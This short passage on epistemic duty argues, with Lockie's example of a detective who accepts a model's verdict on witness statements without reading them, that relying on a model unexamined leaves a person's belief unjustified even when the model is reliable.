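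People who use models still have duties about what they believe. Suppose Lockie's detective had given the witness statements to a model and accepted its conclusion without reading the statements or asking how well such models do on this kind of task. Even if the model was reliable and reasoned well from the statements to the right suspect, the detective would have neglected his duties, and his own belief would be unjustified in Lockie's sense.
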